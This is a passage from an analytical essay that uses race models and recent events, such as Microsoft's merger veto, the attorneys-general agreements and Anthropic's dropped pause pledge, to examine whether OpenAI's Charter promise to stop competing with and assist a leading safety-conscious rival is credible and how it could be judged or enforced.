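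Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is reliable, meaning that it usually keeps its word even when doing so hurts it. Suppose also that a reliable company would break a promise like this one 10% of the time, and an unreliable company 50% of the time. If A broke the promise, B should lower its estimate of the chance that A is reliable from 50% to 17%.

### Microsoft's power to block a merger

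The first known threat to OpenAI's clause came in 2019, the year after the company published it, when OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI and later a founder of its rival Anthropic, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. Farrow and Marantz report that keeping the clause, which they call "merge-and-assist", was at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

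According to the profile, Altman denied that the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud and a colleague confirmed it. Altman says he doesn't remember this. Tech Brew's summary of the profile attributes the story that Amodei lobbied for the clause to his own notes, so the account of the quarrel comes largely from Amodei's side. The dispute at least shows that someone inside the company regarded the clause as a real commitment.

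Even with such a veto, OpenAI could stop and assist, as the Charter describes, without a merger. For example, it could end its largest training runs and send researchers to the leader. But a merger is the most complete form of help and the hardest to reverse, and the provision gave a say over it to an investor that had made no such promise. This reverses Schelling's idea of a chosen agent, because the power to refuse went to a party with less reason to stop than the pledger had.

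A separate clause in the Microsoft deal, easily confused with this one, would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history and concludes that it appeared to end in April 2026. Under the terms of October 2025, Microsoft's rights run until 2032 and it may commercialise AGI independently, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. The end of the clause matters for an exit because, if OpenAI stopped competing, Microsoft might continue the race with OpenAI's technology.

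### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, in merger talks with Anthropic just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then chief scientist and a board member, described the talks under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, which might have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI, according to The Information's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks* (2025).

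The talks soon collapsed. Sutskever blamed "practical obstacles", which Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* says were probably the two companies' complicated agreements with investors. He also testified that other board members were much more supportive of the merger than he was, and that Helen Toner, then a director, had suggested it. Toner publicly rejected this, writing that she had not made the call between the board and Anthropic happen and that she disagreed with his recollection that other members favoured a merger.

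None of these accounts describes the talks as an attempt to carry out the Charter. A crisis over OpenAI's leadership prompted them, whereas the clause requires a rival that is close to AGI. The talks are still the best available test of whether the two companies could merge, and the result is not encouraging. They ended within days, even with Altman gone and Anthropic interested. A pledger that had reached an agreement with its investors beforehand would have had a better chance of merging.

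### What the attorneys general secured

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its business from the nonprofit that controlled it. The proposal did not mention the clause or the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated with OpenAI for most of the following year. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan that made the business a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding documents. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors.

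In the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the new corporation (the PBC) agrees to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) go further and include using those principles. Not For Private Gain reports that an attorney in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

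The coalition welcomed this as a renewed promise to stop and assist, but objected that the promise would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The 80,000 Hours summary calls the commitment "binding", which seems too strong. In the interview, Whitmer, who helped write the coalition's statement, said he would have liked to see parts of the Charter in the certificate. He expects the Charter to guide the attorneys general in their oversight even if it doesn't guide the company, which he considers the next best thing.

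The California memorandum has some force of its own, because neither side can end it alone and a San Francisco court would hear disputes. But its terms apply only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so a rival that had reached the trigger and wanted the promised help would apparently have no claim under it. OpenAI's nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or of the corporation's mission, but edits to the Charter aren't listed among the changes that require notice. A court would also have to decide what such a loosely worded clause requires.

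These rules would also apply if the corporation quit the race by merging. It needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell itself or its material assets, and the notice period gives the attorney general time to review the deal. Neither rule seems likely to stop a merger that serves the mission, but an opponent could use either one to delay it.

### Directors who may not consider profit

The restructuring also makes the corporation's directors something like Schelling's agent with different incentives. On safety and security issues, they are allowed to consider only the mission, not what shareholders would gain or lose. If nine-tenths of a prize of 1,000 were commercial, directors who ignored that part would value the prize at 100, and the lead at which they would willingly stop would fall from about 6.1 to 1.24. Their duty could therefore make the promise self-enforcing in many races where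 it otherwise would not be.

Much depends on whether stepping aside for a safer rival counts as a "safety issue". OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that term, which Not For Private Gain (2026) criticizes. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and halt model releases. Those powers would help stop OpenAI from competing with new products, but they don't obviously cover lending staff to another company.

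The directors' independence is also doubtful. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, counts only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who don't also sit on the corporation's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September. The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the corporation. It holds a 26% stake and will receive more shares if the corporation's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

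There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. Delaying a product is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a race, so his testimony shows only that the committee can impose small sacrifices.

Kolter gave that evidence at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Altman of having stolen a charity. The trial also covered the founders' arguments about control of the for-profit business, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). The case is relevant to the exit pledge mainly because it made Kolter's and Sutskever's testimony public. Musk's central complaint was that OpenAI had turned to profit, not that it had refused to make way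 for a rival.

### Two sets of principles

OpenAI's principles of April 2026 leave out the promise to stop competing. However, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could do some of the same good as the promise, but no set condition would trigger it, and OpenAI would stay in the race, proceeding once it and the others had solved the problem.

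In the document, OpenAI also promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change, but it doesn't mention the clause or explain its absence. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the new principles could be read as adding to it without replacing anything. They could also be read as the company's real view of what it owes its rivals. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five new principles, which favours the second reading.

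In September, the Not For Private Gain coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out. The coalition wanted this included in OpenAI's first annual public report on progress towards its mission, which the restructuring agreements require. By then, Farrow and Marantz had suggested that the time to invoke the clause had arguably already come.

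Altman's statements from the autumn of 2026 lean towards cooperation among all the leading companies. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports an interview in which he said he wanted the industry to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose a starting point for shared safety standards and want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also write that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power."

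That last point is in tension with an exit pledge. If competition prevents a dangerous concentration of power, then leaving the race creates one danger while removing another, and a falls. If the new danger cancels 7 of the 10 percentage points of risk that A's exit removes, A would rather keep racing even with θ = 3, as in the earlier case where its help made B faster. A pledger can sincerely come to this view, and a rival that reads its public statements should lower q.

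### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew a different promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

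Anthropic was saying, in effect, that the benefit of stopping alone had become too small. If the others keep racing, a pause removes little danger and the company still loses its place. An exit pledge is less open to this objection because the pledger stops only for a project it considers careful, and then helps that project stay ahead. But a pledger that doubted its rivals' safety, or feared a reckless third developer, could make the same argument.

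Anthropic's decision also illustrates a weakness of any promise that the promiser can rewrite. A company can usually see the trigger coming and change the text a year earlier, which looks better than breaking the promise at the last moment and has the same effect on rivals. B therefore has to consider both whether the pledge will still exist when B reaches the trigger and whether A would honour it.

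### Why an unenforceable promise may still matter

A promise can change A's decision even if A is able to break it. If A loses an amount c by breaking it, through lawsuits or lost staff and goodwill, A stops when a + c ≥ F. With V = 1,000 and a = 20, a loss of c = 20 lowers the required lead from about 6.1 to 4. This won't make A keep its promise in a close race for an enormous prize, but it helps when A is undecided.

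Employees are probably the most immediate deterrent to breaking the promise. Farrow and Marantz describe an early OpenAI plan to raise money by setting national governments against one another. They report that executives abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting, though Brockman has said the idea was not serious. A written clause gives employees something definite to hold their managers to. But those who care most may have left by the time it matters. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020.

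The clause also helps a director who already wants to stop. Giving up the race would otherwise look like a betrayal of the shareholders, but the clause lets the director point to a published principle that investors knew about when they bought their shares. Not For Private Gain makes a similar point about the mission as a whole, saying the clause shows that building AGI and making sure it benefits humanity are different goals, and that the second may sometimes require OpenAI not to compete.

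Even a doubtful promise can make rivals more careful, because they would gain so much if it were kept. In the version of the running example where both sides would lose 200 in a disaster, if B were certain that A would stop for a careful rival, it would sacrifice up to 84% of its early effort's effectiveness to qualify. It would still sacrifice up to 66% if it put the chance at 50%, and up to 23% if it put the chance at 10%. A rival that thinks A will probably break its promise may therefore still find some precautions worth taking, provided that it can't fake them.

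OpenAI could raise its rivals' estimate of the chance that it would keep the promise, even before the promise is triggered. It could name the body that would decide, ask Microsoft and other investors to waive in advance any right to block the help, and draft the agreement that the Charter leaves for later. These steps would not commit OpenAI to stop in a race it still expected to win. But each would have drawbacks for OpenAI, and a company that never meant to keep the promise would have little reason to accept them.

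## Disputes over who leads and whether the condition is met

Even a pledger that intends to keep its promise must decide when the promise applies. Under its Charter, OpenAI must judge how close the rival is to AGI, how close OpenAI itself is, what counts as AGI, and whether the rival is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". If each of these four judgements independently had an 84% chance of favouring the rival, all four would favour it only about half the time.

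How close a rival is to success can only be forecast, and a small disagreement between forecasters can change whether the condition is met. Suppose the promise applies once the rival has a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. A forecaster who expects success at a steady rate of 0.4 a year puts that chance at 55%, while one who expects a rate of 0.3 puts it at 45%. The outcome won't show which forecaster was right, because a project with a 55% chance still misses the two-year mark 45% of the time.

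If both companies are within two years of AGI, the words "before we do" leave it unclear whether OpenAI must stop. People could also dispute whether a system meets the Charter's definition of AGI, since it might outperform people at most office work but very little physical work. A company that declared it had already built AGI would never have to step aside, because no rival could then build it first. The rival must also be "safety-conscious", and one participant in an early forum discussion of the clause suspected that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, meant something different by that term than OpenAI did.

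### Why the pledger leans towards "not yet"

Suppose B reaches the trigger and leads A by one unit of progress. A's estimate of the lead has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit, so about two-thirds of its estimates fall within one unit of the true lead. A stops if it estimates that B is ahead.

If A's errors are normally distributed and favour neither side, it concedes 84% of the time. If they favour A by one unit on average, its average estimate is a tie and it concedes 50% of the time. If they favour A by two units on average, it concedes 16% of the time.

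Even an unbiased company can overestimate its position in the race, because it sees its own internal models but only its rivals' released ones. Suppose each company's best internal model is one unit ahead of its latest released model. If company A compares its internal model with B's released model, it overestimates its position relative to B by one unit. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) describes a real case of such a gap. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. A comparison of released products would have missed that model.

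Evidence of a rival's progress can usually be interpreted in more than one way. According to Ding, Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in an interview. He may have had a point about the presentation, but a company that has promised to quit when a rival pulls ahead has a strong motive to find such explanations convincing. Ding also cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That problem is a long way from AGI, but OpenAI responded to news that somebody else might be ahead by speeding up, whereas the exit pledge requires a company to stop competing.

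Even an honest pledger can reasonably be somewhat reluctant to stop, because it loses more by stopping mistakenly than by racing on mistakenly. Suppose A initially thinks that it and B are equally likely to be ahead by one unit, and that stopping is worth 20 to A whoever leads. Stopping leaves A 13.75 better off than racing on if B leads, but 36.25 worse off if A leads. A should therefore stop only if it is at least 72.5% sure that B leads, which requires an estimated lead for B of about half a unit.

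An unbiased pledger that follows this rule concedes 70% of the time when B leads and mistakenly concedes 7% of the time when A leads. If it conceded whenever it estimated that B was ahead, those figures would be 84% and 16%. When the pledger doesn't concede, B can't easily tell from outside whether it is being cautious in this way or overrating its own position.

### What doubt does to the race

These percentages are values of the exit probability, q. Since A's exit is worth 43.75 to a leading B, B's stake in arriving first is 50 + 43.75q. The table assumes that a = 20 and that both sides foresee how often A will concede.

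| How far A flatters itself | Exit probability (q) | B's stake | B's effort before the trigger | Combined effort before the trigger | Expected total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 84% | 86.8 | 18.5 | 26.6 | 42.3 |
| One unit | 50% | 71.9 | 16.8 | 27.0 | 52.7 |
| Two units | 16% | 56.9 | 14.1 | 26.0 | 60.3 |

Compared with no pledge, a guaranteed exit raises B's spending before the trigger from 12.5 to 18.9 and cuts the expected total from 62.5 to 36.6. Doubt again reduces the saving faster than it reduces the extra racing. When A overrates itself by two units, B still makes a quarter of the extra effort, but less than a tenth of the saving remains.

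How long competition lasts changes in a similar way. In the earlier timing example, where B has to pay to finish alone, competition lasts four years on average without a pledge and 2.7 years when exit is certain. At the three values of q in the table, the average is 2.9, 3.4 and 3.8 years.

Better measurement helps only a pledger whose bias is smaller than the rival's lead. If A halves its random error, an unbiased A concedes 98% of the time instead of 84%. But an A that overestimates its own position by two units concedes only 2% of the time instead of 16%, because its random errors are now less often large enough to offset its bias.

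### Racing without knowing who is ahead

In most of the race models so far, contestants can see each other's progress. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, study a patent race between two firms that can't. Each firm improves an invention through a series of random advances, and either can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. The firm that patents first gets more than the other.

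A firm knows nothing about its opponent except that it has not patented yet. In the model's equilibrium, a firm patents once its invention is worth more than a certain threshold. The threshold falls over time because the longer a firm's opponent goes without patenting, the more likely the opponent is to have an invention nearly good enough to patent.

When progress is public, each firm fears coming second, so it is willing to patent a slightly weaker invention to be first. This makes its rival willing to patent an even weaker one. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that, under some conditions on the payoffs, the race is shorter on average when progress is public than when it is secret.

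B's claim to have met the trigger is a little like a patent application, because it would end the race in B's favour. If B could see that A was also close to meeting the trigger, it would be tempted to make its claim early, on thin evidence. If A's progress were hidden, B could take longer to build a stronger case, though it would accept weaker evidence the longer it waited. The comparison is imperfect because A can dispute B's claim and keep racing. Offering B more help might not make it claim sooner. In the patent model, stronger patent rights can delay patenting when research is expensive, because they also make it more valuable to wait for a better invention.

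Hiding the final move as well as the progress has the opposite effect. In Bai (2022), *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, two players investigate whether a risky venture is sound before deciding whether to commit to it. Neither can see when the other commits, so a player may fall behind without noticing. Bai finds that this gives the players more reason to move first, so they investigate less. For some starting beliefs, they don't investigate at all, even if investigation is free, because the delay might lose them first place. Instead, they choose at random between going ahead and giving up. If developers could reach the Charter's trigger unseen, A would not know that it was time to stop, and both sides would have more reason to cut short their testing.

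Rivals also draw conclusions from who is still racing. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, model two firms, each with some private evidence about whether a project is promising. Each firm sees only whether the other has quit, and takes the other's staying as evidence that the project is promising. A firm stays as long as the prize multiplied by its expected rate of success covers its running costs. With a prize of 100 and costs of 10 a year, it stays while that rate is at least 0.1 a year.

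Suppose B expects a rate of 0.12, partly because A is still in the race. A then quits, which reveals that A's evidence was worse than B had assumed, and B's estimate drops to 0.08. B quits immediately and wishes it had left earlier. The economists call this the "survivor's curse". They mention fifth-generation computing, a design based on massive parallelism, as a possible historical case. Teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and Europe took it up in the 1980s, and all abandoned it around the start of the 1990s.

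An exit under a pledge should make B more confident. If A leaves because it judges that B will probably succeed, B learns that a well-informed competitor thinks highly of its project. But A might have run out of money or hope and be citing the pledge to save face, so B would need to see A's reasons before taking much encouragement. If a pledger instead stays in and keeps saying that the condition hasn't been met, its rivals may take its persistence as a sign that it knows a way to win.

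### Whether publishing the gap is safe

To apply a pledge, somebody has to compare the contestants, and publishing the comparison can change how careful they are. In the precipice model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to this model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves the odds of winning. A side whose performance is ahead by k has odds of e^(mk) to 1. With m = 6, a lead of 0.18 gives odds of about three to one, the same as θ = 3 in the running example.

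In this model, states compete less when they learn that the gap between them is wide, but cut back on safety to get in front when they learn that they are nearly level. When decisiveness (m) is low, cutting safety gains little, and the race is safer if capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own. In the main example, where enmity is high, making capabilities public increases the risk of disaster once m exceeds about 6.

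This makes an exit pledge hard to time. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology gets closer and the remaining steps become clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 the American government could forecast the remaining work fairly accurately. A pledge requires a comparison late in the race, when publishing a narrow gap is most dangerous. The pledger also has the least reason to keep its word when the gap is narrow. A confidential comparison would avoid part of this danger, although the contestants would still learn the result.

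### Exaggerating and hiding progress

B can influence A's judgement by choosing what to show. A rival that really leads gains 43.75 from A's exit. A rival that is behind gains more from a successful bluff, which raises its expected payoff from 6.25 to 100, before any cost of finishing. If a failed bluff lowered its payoff by 5 through lost credibility, bluffing would be worthwhile whenever it had more than about a 5% chance of working. A pledger that accepted claims without proof would therefore attract false claims from the contestants least entitled to its help.

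A bluff can backfire against an opponent that has made no promise. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would think it was too far behind to catch up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the Americans responded by building faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000.

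The Americans had made a similar mistake about Germany during the Second World War. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Overestimating a rival makes an ordinary contestant race harder, but might make a pledger quit a race it was winning.

A rival that leads may prefer to hide it. Suppose that if B reveals its position and A doesn't stop, A works harder, which lowers B's payoff by 10. Revealing is worthwhile for B only if q is above about 19%. B would show its progress to a pledger that overrated itself by one unit, but not to one that overrated itself by two. A pledger known for saying that the condition isn't met yet would therefore see less of the evidence that might change its mind.

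Secrecy can also prevent a race from starting. South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the programme led none of its rivals to build their own weapons, because other countries did not know how far it had progressed.

Whether a firm gains by proving its progress depends on where its opponent stands. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies a race that takes two breakthroughs to win, with costs that rise with the square of effort. When all progress is public, solving his equations without discounting gives these efforts, relative to a level start:

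| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no breakthrough | 100 | 70 |
| Firm has one breakthrough | 106 | 186 |

Learning that a rival has made a breakthrough discourages a firm that has not made its own and encourages one that has. When progress is private and firms can choose to prove it, a successful firm must therefore guess whether its opponent has also succeeded before deciding whether to reveal its breakthrough. Kocourek finds that a successful firm reveals at once only if the research is difficult, because the opponent then probably hasn't succeeded and won't soon. If the research is easy, the firm keeps quiet. If the difficulty is intermediate, each successful firm would like the other to reveal first. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other never reveals its own.

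An exit pledge gives B a stronger reason to reveal its success, because proof of it could make A quit the race. But B can prove only its own success. Kocourek assumes that a firm can prove it has had a breakthrough without leaking its method, but cannot prove that it hasn't had one. So B could show everything it had achieved and A could still claim to be level, and neither could prove who was right unless A opened its laboratory to inspection.

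Silence is also hard to interpret. In Song and Zhao's model, firms announce early successes to secure the reward for them and conceal only later ones. An outsider who took late silence as a lack of progress would be wrong in the period that matters most for triggering the promise.

A rival that wants to qualify as safety-conscious has reason to publish safety warnings. Ding models a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own system. A warning helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory is well advanced, which may prompt a competitor to speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from that, so they stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced laboratories with such a finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and a competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings. A pledger that judged its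 rivals' progress by their public warnings would therefore tend to overlook the rivals closest to the goal.

If B trusted A's pledge, B would have less to fear from publishing a warning that showed how advanced it was, because the warning would bring A closer to stopping. In Ding's model, such a warning can only provoke the competitor into pursuit or leave its plans unchanged.

### The argument that the clause already applies

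Well before 2026, outsiders were asking whether OpenAI should apply the clause. In one forum discussion, a commenter noted that Altman expected AGI sooner than almost anyone and wondered whether somebody could persuade him that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was within two years of it. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, another commenter asked why a company serious about avoiding a race did not join forces with DeepMind straight away. Someone replied that DeepMind answered to managers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who were less aware of the risks, so a merger would not end the race and would complicate ownership. The commenter accepted this but asked why that would be different later.

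A pledger that wouldn't help a rival today because of who owns it will probably still refuse when that rival is close to AGI. If it already knows it would refuse to help a particular company, it could announce this now so that the company doesn't count on the pledge.

In March 2026 a writer named Lumiste argued that the condition had been met, citing public leaderboards of AI models and Altman's forecasts of when AGI would arrive. OpenAI can't easily dismiss those forecasts, because they come from its own chief executive.

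The leaderboards are weaker evidence. They leave out models that companies haven't released, and a model may be on top because it was released most recently. They also measure performance on today's tests, and a company could lead on those while a competitor was closer to a system that could do most paid work.

Altman forecasts when AGI will arrive, but the trigger depends on how likely one particular rival is to build it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that at least one of three equally placed laboratories will succeed within two years. If their chances are independent, each has only a 42% chance, which is below the better-than-even chance that the Charter gives as an example of a trigger. For each to pass that threshold, the chance that at least one succeeds would have to exceed 87.5%. The laboratories' chances are probably not independent, since they face many of the same technical obstacles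 and learn from each other, which would bring each one's chance closer to the overall figure. But Altman might also expect AGI soon because he expects OpenAI to build it.

Lumiste's evidence therefore does not show that a particular rival had met the condition, but it does put some pressure on OpenAI to name a better measure. The Charter provides none, and a pledger that rejects every measure others propose without offering its own can indefinitely deny that the condition has been met.

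### Outside judges

The simplest way to deal with a biased judge is to appoint a neutral one. Suppose a neutral panel knows less than A does, so its error is twice as large. When B leads by one unit, the panel finds B ahead 69% of the time, compared with 50% if A is the judge and overestimates its own position by one unit. But when A leads by one unit, the panel wrongly tells A to stop 31% of the time, while A would stop by mistake only 2% of the time. A company that thinks it is winning would therefore be reluctant to agree to such a panel.

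Giving the panel access to both companies' internal systems would reduce its mistakes in both directions. With an error of half a unit, it would be right 98% of the time when either company led by one unit. Access to A's systems alone would not be enough, because B's unreleased models might meet the condition.

B may be more willing to give that access if the results stay confidential. Ding suggests that an oversight body or independent evaluator hold mandatory, confidential records of laboratories' evaluations, including findings that companies choose not to publish. When Ding adds a voluntary confidential channel to the earlier example in the model, competitors speed up after only 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and nearly a third of laboratories with a dangerous finding, advanced or not, now report it publicly or privately. An exit pledge could use similar records, with the evaluator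 telling A only whether B had met the condition.

It also matters how quickly firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each race, pause or advance at any speed in between while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Restraint is harder to sustain if progress stays hidden until deployment, because a firm that starts racing can build up a lead before the other responds. Suppose both firms are advancing at half speed to keep pace with safety research, and progress stays hidden for six months. A firm that secretly raced would be three months of full-speed work ahead before its competitor noticed. A panel that inspected companies once a year could miss a lead of six months of full-speed work.

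Sharing results more widely might have other benefits. Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2021), in *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption*, find that competing researchers who are unsure whether a breakthrough is possible may experiment more, and welfare may be higher, when they share their results. More experimentation is welcome if it means more testing before deployment, but less so if it brings a dangerous technology sooner.

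### Pretraining loss as a common measure

A shared numerical measure would leave less to a panel's discretion. In November 2026 OpenAI published a candidate, its record of pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, one not yet trained as an assistant or agent, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI used its own code as the text. It is harder to exaggerate progress with a record covering several years of models than with a single impressive demonstration, and forecasters can extend the record's trend.

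Test results on OpenAI's private code can't yet show who is ahead, because they cover only one company. Rivals can't test their models on that code, and OpenAI has good reasons not to hand it over. An outside evaluator could keep a collection of text secret and run every company's internal models on it. Since companies divide text into units of different sizes, the evaluator would have to convert the results to a common scale, such as loss per character.

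Even then, loss would not capture the effect of the training that turns a text predictor into an agent that can do a job, so two companies with equal loss might have systems with very different abilities. Loss would also depend on the choice of text. If the collection included code written by AI, loss might fall partly because that code was easier for other AI systems to predict.

The largest disagreement might be over which trend to extend. The evaluation organisation METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated from OpenAI's data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown in that decline.

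Suppose A and B agreed on a level of loss that counted as AGI. If the remaining gap would take seven years to close at the old pace, it would take one year at the new pace. Any gap that would take between two and 14 years to close at the old pace would fall inside the Charter's two-year window only at the new pace. A could accept the measure, the data and the threshold, and still argue that the condition hasn't been met because the recent acceleration won't last.

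OpenAI would find that argument awkward to make. In its own post, it called an avalanche of advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, and such advances could bring its rivals within two years of AGI too. OpenAI could still maintain that it was ahead of them, but nobody can check this from one company's loss record.

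## Three or more contestants, and pledges by several

If one of two contestants quits a race, the competition ends. But several companies are trying to build AGI, so if one quit, the others would still be racing each other.

Suppose A, B and C are equally effective and compete in a single-stage race for V = 100. Each puts in 22.2 units of effort and expects a net gain of 11.1. If A leaves without helping anyone, B and C each face less opposition, so an extra unit of effort improves their odds by more than before. Each therefore puts in more effort, although total effort falls.

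| | All three race | A leaves | A leaves and doubles B's effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort by each remaining contestant | 22.2 | 25 | 22.2 |
| Total effort | 66.7 | 50 | 44.4 |
| B's chance of winning | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| C's chance of winning | 33% | 50% | 33% |

When A's help doubles B's effectiveness, C's effort, chance of winning and net gain are the same as before A left. B gains A's chance of winning, and the 22.2 that A would have spent is saved. Because B's effort now counts double, the two remaining projects together make progress as fast as the original three did. A's exit alone would have slowed the technology down, but A's help cancels that effect.

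### A third contestant that is careless or ahead

Suppose A, B and C are equally likely to win, and the chance of disaster is 10% if A or B wins and 30% if C, which is less careful, wins. The average risk is 16.7% when all three race. If A leaves without helping B, the risk rises to 20%, because C wins half the time. If A's help doubles B's effectiveness, the risk returns to 16.7%, and if it triples B's effectiveness, the risk falls to 15%. These figures leave out any danger from haste, which would fall if A left without helping. A pledger that is more careful than the average competitor therefore can't assume that leaving reduces the risk.

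The Charter's wording partly allows for this. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with the project it assists, not with everyone, so OpenAI could assist B while still racing against C.

The clause does not cover a race in which the careless project is ahead. To see what could happen then, we need a formula for unequal contestants, which *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) provides. Adapted to n contestants that want the same prize but differ in effectiveness, it gives contestant i a chance of winning of

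pᵢ = 1 − (n − 1)/(θᵢT),

where T is the sum of 1/θ over all contestants. Contestant i then spends Vpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and has an expected net gain of Vpᵢ².

If C is three times as effective as each of A and B, C wins 71% of the time and the others 14% each. C doesn't qualify for help, so A's pledge doesn't apply. But if A joined B anyway and doubled B's effectiveness, the chance that a careful project wins would rise from 29% to 40%. C would raise its effort from 20.4 to 24 in response. It might also take fewer precautions, since in the precipice model a leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks.

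### How a third contestant weakens the pledge

Now suppose B, which does qualify, has the threefold lead, with A and C behind it. B's expected net gain is 51.0 if everyone races on. If A stops without helping, B's gain rises only to 56.25, because B still has to beat C. A's exit therefore adds only about 5 to B's gain, compared with 43.75 when A is B's only opponent. C's gain rises from 2.0 to 6.25, although C has promised nothing.

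A's help matters more in this race than in one with only two contestants, where B wins once A has gone and help can only make finishing quicker, cheaper or safer. If A's help doubles B's effectiveness, B's gain rises to 73.5 and C's falls back to 2.0. Most of what B gets from the pledge in a three-way race comes from the promise to assist.

A also gives up less by stopping, since racing on would bring it only 2.0. If A would lose 200 in a disaster, it would willingly stop if doing so reduced the risk by about one percentage point. So the promise is easier to keep in a crowded race, but keeping it also achieves less.

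An exit can draw in a contestant who would otherwise stay out. In the formula, at least two contestants always take part, but a third joins only if it is effective enough. If B is three times as effective as A, C joins only if it is more than three-quarters as effective as A. Suppose C is 70% as effective as A and stays out. If A then quits, C competes, and B's expected net gain is 65.7 instead of the 100 B would get without C.

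### Two rivals that both want the help

The Charter does not specify what OpenAI should do if two qualifying projects come close to AGI together. In the single-stage race, if A doubles the effectiveness of one of two equal rivals, B and C, the one it helps can expect a net gain of 44.4 and the other 11.1. Each rival therefore gains 33.3 by being the one A helps. If B and C compete for that help in a Tullock contest, each spends 8.3 on it, which brings total effort to 61.1. That is more than the 50 they would have spent if A had left without helping anyone, and not much less than the original 66.7.

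Whether this extra effort is wasted depends on how A chooses. If A promises to help the more careful project, B and C have a reason to put the effort into precautions, at least where A can tell real precautions from ones made for show. If A chooses by personal contacts or commercial terms, they will put it into lobbying. A could also help both equally, which leaves their odds unchanged and gives them no reason to compete for its help. Safety findings are better suited to equal sharing than computing power, which would speed up both projects' development of the technology.

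### When both sides pledge

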